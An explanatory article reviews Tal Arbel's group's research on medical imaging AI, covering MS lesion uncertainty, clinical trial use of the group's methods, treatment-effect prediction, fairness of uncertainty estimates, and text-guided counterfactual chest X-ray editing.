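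Separating the two sources of uncertainty, as mutual information does in the example above, did not consistently help to find errors. Total uncertainty alone usually worked just as well. So far, the distinction between points A and B seems more useful for understanding errors than for finding them. Falet and colleagues say that work on uncertainty for MS has begun and needs to go further. They also point out that experts have not yet agreed on what counts as a correct lesion outline, which makes any measure of error somewhat uncertain.

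### Are drug trials using her methods?

In 2017 the McGill Reporter wrote, without naming the company, that industrial software used techniques from Arbel's group in "almost all MS clinical trials for new treatments worldwide." The Canadian Academy of Engineering said more cautiously in 2024 that her research had led to image analysis services that "support" MS trials.

The company is almost certainly NeuroRx Research. Its founder is Arbel's longtime co-author, two of her former students went to work there, and it provided the scans shown in the 2018 lesion paper. NeuroRx describes its approach as customized automatic segmentation with expert supervision.

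The best evidence that this work has been used comes from SPRINT-MS, a trial of the drug ibudilast in 255 people with progressive MS that collected scans from 2013 to 2017. *New/Enlarging T2 Lesions in a Progressive Multiple Sclerosis Trial Cohort*, a study led from the Cleveland Clinic, cites *Temporally Consistent Probabilistic Detection of New Multiple Sclerosis Lesions in Brain MRI* (Elliott, Arnold, Collins and Arbel, 2013) as the method used to analyze the trial's scans. The method examines earlier and later scans together, labels the points with a Bayesian classifier and then classifies each possible new lesion. In the trial, an expert checked and corrected every result.

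The Cleveland Clinic researchers compared these results with those of a neuroradiologist who read the scans as in routine practice. The software and its human checker found new or growing lesions in 19.7% of 887 pairs of scans, while the neuroradiologist found them in 5.2%. A second neuroradiologist then reviewed seven pairs with large disagreements, using tools that align the two scans, and found about as many lesions as the software had. This suggests many of the extra lesions were real, although the sample was small and the second reader knew the earlier results. Two of the study's authors also worked at NeuroRx, so it wasn't fully independent.

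So at least one trial used a method from Arbel's group. The academy's wording is safer than "almost all", which is much harder to confirm. When the clinical trial company Clario bought NeuroRx in March 2025, it said that NeuroRx had worked on over 300 trials and supported the approval of 12 MS drugs in the United States since 2011. Those numbers make a large role plausible, but Clario didn't mention Arbel in the announcement or say which software was used to read the scans. The earliest of those approvals also came before the 2013 methods existed. And NeuroRx has competitors, such as IXICO, which offers lesion analysis for trials on its page *Multiple Sclerosis (MS)*.

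The documented use is also of the 2013 method for detecting new lesions, which predates the group's work on dropout. There is no public evidence that any trial has relied on the four uncertainty measures. Hospitals use such software less than trials do, and their radiologists usually count new lesions without it. In NeurologyLive's 2019 interview *Tal Arbel, PhD*, Arbel said of machine learning in medicine that "a lot of these techniques are not regularly used in the clinic."

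## Predicting treatment effects, testing for bias and explaining models

According to her CIFAR profile, Arbel considers explainability, fairness and probabilistic outputs essential for doctors to adopt AI models safely. Her profiles at CIFAR, McGill and Mila contain no views on AI risk or regulation outside medicine.

Her group has recently defined each of these demands in practical terms. A probabilistic output shows a doctor how far a patient's outcome might differ from the prediction. Fairness means that a model's predictions and uncertainty estimates work about equally well for different groups of patients. Explainability means a person can see which features of an image an answer depends on.

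### Why one patient's treatment effect is hidden

A patient who takes a drug for a year and develops three new lesions might have developed five, three or one without it. Nobody can find out which, because she can't repeat the year untreated.

The individual treatment effect is the difference between one patient's expected outcome with a treatment and without it. If yₜ is the outcome on treatment t and y₀ is the outcome on placebo, then:

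ITEₜ = yₜ − y₀

When the outcome is a lesion count, a negative effect means the drug helped. A doctor observes only one of the two terms.

Randomized trials get around this for groups. Chance decides who gets the drug, so the treated and placebo groups are alike on average, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the drug's average effect. The same reasoning works among patients who share certain features x, such as their age and what their scans show. A model can therefore learn:

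τₜ(x) = E[yₜ | x] − E[y₀ | x]

E is the expected value. The model learns the first term from patients who took the drug and the second from patients who took the placebo. Its estimate for one person is an average over similar people, so two patients with identical data get the same prediction even if they would respond differently.

### The 2022 study

*Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis* (Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to MRI scans taken before treatment, using data from 1,817 people with relapsing-remitting MS in four trials. All patients share the first layers of the network, which then splits into five branches, one for placebo and one for each of four drugs. Each patient's outcome is used to train the shared layers and the branch for the treatment that patient received. After training, the network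 predicts every patient's outcome under placebo and under each drug.

The network predicted how many new or growing T2 lesions a patient would develop between the first and second year. Guidelines suggest a stronger drug for patients with three or more, so the researchers also tested how well the network identified patients who would stay below three. For patients on placebo, its average precision was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get 0.46. A model with only clinical information reached 0.72. The scans probably helped, but the gain is no larger than the 0.08 margin of error on each score.

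The predicted treatment effects were also consistent with outcomes at the group level. Among the third of patients predicted to benefit most from a drug, the actual drop in lesions relative to placebo was larger than in the whole group.

Stronger drugs often have worse side effects, so the researchers added a tool that lets a doctor and patient set a penalty for each step up in strength. The tool adds the penalty to the predicted effect and recommends the treatment with the lowest total. After accounting for the penalty, patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment in their trial had fewer lesions than those who received another. Durso-Finley and colleagues acknowledged that lesions are weakly linked to long-term disability, and suggested estimating the uncertainty of the treatment effect as an improvement.

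### Adding uncertainty in 2023

*Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues, 2023) made that improvement, using data from 2,389 patients in the same four trials. The patients had received a placebo, laquinimod, dimethyl fumarate, ocrelizumab or one of two forms of interferon. For each of these, the new network predicts a bell curve of possible outcomes, with mean μ and variance σ². The treatment effect is also a bell curve, with mean μₜ − μ₀ and variance σₜ² + σ₀².

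The invented example below shows why the variance matters. In it, lesion counts follow a bell curve, whereas the real model uses their logarithms.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lesions on the drug | 2 | 2 |
| Expected lesions on placebo | 3 | 3 |
| Variance of each prediction | 2 | 0.125 |
| Expected treatment effect | −1 | −1 |
| Standard deviation of the effect | 2 | 0.5 |
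| Probability that the drug helps | 69% | 98% |

The 2022 model would have treated these patients alike.

Adding the variances assumes that the two outcomes vary independently, which is probably false. If a patient's disease is more active than the scan suggests, she is likely to do worse than predicted on both the drug and the placebo. The two errors would then partly cancel out, and the formula would overstate the uncertainty. No trial can measure this correlation directly, because no patient has both outcomes.

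Pooling the trials is a bigger concern. Randomization makes groups comparable within a trial, but the two OPERA trials compared ocrelizumab with interferon and had no placebo group, so estimating either drug's effect against placebo means comparing patients across trials. The trials had similar recruitment criteria, but their patients may still differ in ways the data don't capture.

The researchers first tested the model on the treatment each patient had actually received. The mean squared error of the predicted log count was 0.59 overall, ranging from 0.95 for laquinimod to 0.04 for ocrelizumab. Very few people on ocrelizumab develop new lesions, so always predicting almost none would give a similarly low error. In the 2022 study, the network's error for the most effective drug was 0.0433, compared with 0.0443 for guessing the average every time. The error fell when the researchers kept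 only the patients with the most certain predictions.

The researchers couldn't calculate the error in the predicted treatment effects, so they calculated lower and upper limits on it. The average squared error is at least the square of the average error. If a drug prevented an average of one lesion per patient and the model predicted an average of 1.5, the average squared error would be at least 0.25. Both limits fell as the predictions became more certain.

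### A second look at a failed drug

Laquinimod did not prove effective for patients as a whole and was never approved. Durso-Finley and colleagues had their model recommend it only when the predicted probability of a benefit was above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the difference in actual lesion counts between treated and placebo patients grew. They concluded that the method can find a subgroup who benefit.

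That result is promising, but a new trial needs to confirm it. Researchers who search a failed trial for people the drug helped will often find some by chance. Testing the model on patients left out of its training reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Uncertainty can also change which drug looks best. The researchers assumed that harm rises steeply with the number of lesions and used a penalty of (lesions + 1)². The expected penalty is then (μ + 1)² + σ², where μ is the predicted mean and σ² the variance, so a wider spread of outcomes raises a drug's penalty. A drug with a mean of 2 lesions and a variance of 4 has an expected penalty of 13, while one with a mean of 2.3 and a variance of 1 has about 11.9, so the second is the better choice despite its higher mean. For one real patient, using this penalty switched the recommendation from laquinimod to interferon. Across the laquinimod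 group, decisions based on the full predicted distribution had a lower average penalty than decisions based on the mean alone. The penalty formula is hypothetical, and a different one could favor different drugs.

A drug company could use the same estimates to choose whom to enroll in a trial. Patients with more certain predicted effects should vary less, which makes a real effect easier to detect. When the researchers held the predicted effect roughly constant and removed the most uncertain patients, the statistical difference between treated and untreated groups became clearer.

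### Are the uncertainty estimates fair?

A model that makes more mistakes on older patients may still be usable if it marks those cases as uncertain, because a doctor then knows to check them. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) tested whether common methods for making accuracy more equal across patient groups also produce good uncertainty estimates for each group.

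| Task | Data | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting skin lesions into eight classes | About 25,000 skin images | Under 60; 60 and over |
| Outlining brain tumors | 260 patients' MRI scans | Small tumors; large tumors |
| Predicting scores on Alzheimer's tests | 865 patients' MRI scans | Under 70; 70 and over |

Mehta and colleagues first divided the tumor scans by imaging center and found no bias, so they divided them by tumor size instead. They chose size, which is not a demographic trait, because programs are known to do worse on small tumors.

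They measured fairness by the gap in performance between the two groups:

fairness gap = |performance in group 1 − performance in group 2|

They then removed the most uncertain predictions and measured the gap again. If the uncertainty estimates are good for both groups, the gap should shrink and performance on the remaining cases should not fall. The estimates came from three separately trained networks, each run 20 times with Monte Carlo dropout.

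The researchers compared ordinary training with two remedies. Data balancing trains the network on equal numbers of examples from each group. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) reweights the groups' errors during training so that the network can't do well overall while performing poorly on one group.

Balancing reduced the initial gap between age groups on skin lesions, but accuracy fell for both groups, and the gap widened as uncertain predictions were removed. It had much the same effect on the Alzheimer's scores, though the initial improvement was slight. For tumors, balancing reduced the initial gap in outlining the whole tumor, but this gap also grew as uncertain predictions were removed.

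GroupDRO did best on the Alzheimer's scores, with smaller errors, a smaller gap and better uncertainty estimates. On tumors it performed about the same as ordinary training. On skin lesions it raised accuracy somewhat but left a large gap. Filtering reduced that gap but did not close it for every class. So fairer average performance did not reliably come with fairer uncertainty estimates, and neither remedy worked for all three tasks.

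Balancing the dataset may look worse here than it should. To get equal numbers, the researchers had to discard most of the larger group's scans, which left 60 tumor scans for training instead of 198. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from having less data. Collecting more scans from the smaller group would be a better way to balance a dataset, but it is slower and more expensive.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident for one group of patients. *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness* (Shui, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce this bias without defining the groups in advance.

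### Editing a chest X-ray with words

A model can easily classify a chest X-ray correctly for the wrong reason. Patients with pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, often have tubes or other medical devices that show up in the image, so a network trained to detect the fluid may learn to detect the devices instead.

A counterfactual image, a generated version of a patient's scan with one thing changed, such as the disease removed, can expose this. Many earlier methods used a disease classifier to guide the changes, so the classifier's mistakes could affect the images. In one example, the generated image still showed the diseased area, but the biased classifier classified it as healthy.

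In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) used text instructions instead. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, using CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Generators of this type learn by removing random noise from pictures, with a caption as a guide, until they can produce a picture that fits a new caption. CheXpert has only yes-or-no labels for diseases and devices, so the researchers turned the labels into short captions. They retrained only the part of the generator that removes noise.

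To edit an X-ray, PRISM compresses the image, adds noise to it, and then removes the noise under a changed caption, such as one describing the same patient without medical devices. It uses a repeatable procedure for this, which helps preserve the rest of the image. A final check compares the change in the image with the change in the caption:

score = (ΔX · ΔT) / (‖ΔX‖ ‖ΔT‖)

ΔX is the difference between numerical summaries of the two images, and ΔT is the corresponding difference for the two captions. The score is 1 when ΔX and ΔT point in the same direction. PRISM discards edits that score below 0.1.

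Kumar and colleagues compared how PRISM and GANterfactual, an older method guided by a classifier, remove medical devices from images. PRISM changed the images less, with an average difference of 0.031 against 0.091, and shifted a classifier's output more, by 0.845 against 0.781. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because they used a different classifier to judge each method. The images also differed in resolution.

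The more convincing evidence for PRISM is that its edited images improved the classifier. The original classifier often still detected devices after PRISM had removed them, probably because it was relying on signs of pleural effusion. When the researchers added edited images to its training data, its accuracy on real test images rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for effusion and from 0.86 to 0.88 for devices.

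PRISM's edits show what the image generator associates with a disease, but they don't directly explain a diagnosis, because a separate classifier may rely on something else. To learn about the classifier, a researcher has to give it the edited image and see whether its prediction changes.

### When a plausible image is causally wrong

When Kumar and colleagues instructed PRISM to remove cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from an image, it also removed the patient's pacemaker but left tubes and electrode stickers in place. It kept the pacemaker when instructed to remove pleural effusion. The training labels mentioned only "support devices", not pacemakers specifically, so PRISM had learned the link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly from the images.

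The result looks like a normal X-ray with a healthy heart, but it may be wrong for this patient. People need pacemakers for other reasons, some of which don't show on an X-ray, so this patient might still have had one with a heart of normal size. The generator has learned which features tend to appear together, but that isn't enough to work out what would have happened to one patient if a single fact had been different.

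*Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) warns that edits made by its text-guided image generator may reflect spurious correlations. The paper compares the generator with a structural causal model, in which researchers specify in advance what affects what. Such a model infers the patient's hidden characteristics from the original image, changes one fact and calculates the consequences. The generator made sharper images and changed the requested feature more reliably. The causal model is better suited in principle to "what if" questions, but its results depend on the researchers having specified the right causes, and in these tests it altered the anatomy shown in patients' images.

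PRISM also rebuilt the anatomy behind some tubes incorrectly, and in one case removing devices made the patient look more female. A doctor might notice the anatomical errors but could easily miss the change in apparent sex.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Arbel's group has since moved from predicting the number of future lesions to predicting where they will appear. In *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks*, Favero, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional scans from 2,131 trial patients. The model uses scans from before treatment and one year later, along with the patient's treatment, to predict the lesions likely to form in the second year. Each run starts from different noise and produces a different possible outcome, so many runs can be combined into a map of lesion risk.

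The model's accuracy varied widely between treatments. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 at identifying which placebo patients would have any new lesions, but only 0.54 for patients on a weak form of interferon. It scored 0.87 for ocrelizumab, but so few patients on that drug develop new lesions that the test group probably included only one or two who did. The researchers also drew one patient's possible outcomes under several drugs. In these predictions, stronger drugs led to fewer lesions, as expected, but the researchers left measuring the treatment effects to later work.

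Favero and colleagues compared their generator with guesses based on how common lesions were in each group, which is an easy standard to beat. *FORESEE-MS* (October 2026), on forecasting lesions from a single scan without treatment information, compares forecasts with an atlas of where lesions usually form. This standard is harder because a model has to use information about the particular patient to do better.

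Much of the group's other work involves foundation models, which researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The group trained one on 44,958 unlabeled brain scans from 18,759 patients, according to abstracts on Arbel's Mila page. After further training, it outperformed the comparison models on four tasks. In a related project on Alzheimer's disease, a method that handles varying numbers of scans taken at different intervals outperformed ordinary supervised training on six of seven tasks.

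Multimodal models combine images with text or other data. In *Pixel Perfect MegaMed* (2025), TehraniNasab, Kumar and colleagues built one that generates chest X-rays with four times as many pixels as PRISM's. Adding 2,000 generated images per disease to 100 real ones improved most classification results. But the model had been trained on tens of thousands of real X-rays, so this doesn't show that a hospital with only 100 images could get the same improvement. The researchers warn that the model tends to invent fine detail at extreme resolutions, which is a serious flaw if a doctor is looking for something small.

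Multimodal language models can also give wrong answers with high confidence. For Prompt4Trust, the group trained a small language model to write extra instructions that bring a larger model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, by Shen, Szeto and colleagues, addresses differences between demographic groups in how reliable that confidence is when models classify medical images from a few examples.

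The group's agent system, *AURA* (2025), combines several of these methods. A language model receives a chest X-ray and a question, writes code to run a tool, and uses the result to choose its next step. The tools can outline anatomy, detect disease and produce counterfactual images. A user can test an explanation by requesting an edited image, but an agent that relies on such images can also repeat their causal mistakes.

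In 2026, Kumar, TehraniNasab, Emily Kaczmarek and Arbel presented *PIKACHU* at MIDL, according to ML Anthology's *Arbel, Tal*. Going by the paper's full title, the method adapts to varied clinical uses "in context", which usually means from examples supplied with a request, without retraining.

Arbel's collaborators at Google Research and Stanford include Mohammad Havaei, who co-wrote the PRISM paper, and Mingyang Li, who worked with Shen on calibration. Biogen, Novartis, Roche/Genentech, Teva and other companies supplied the trial data for the treatment studies. The data are proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the studies. PRISM is easier to check because its X-rays, code and trained model are public.
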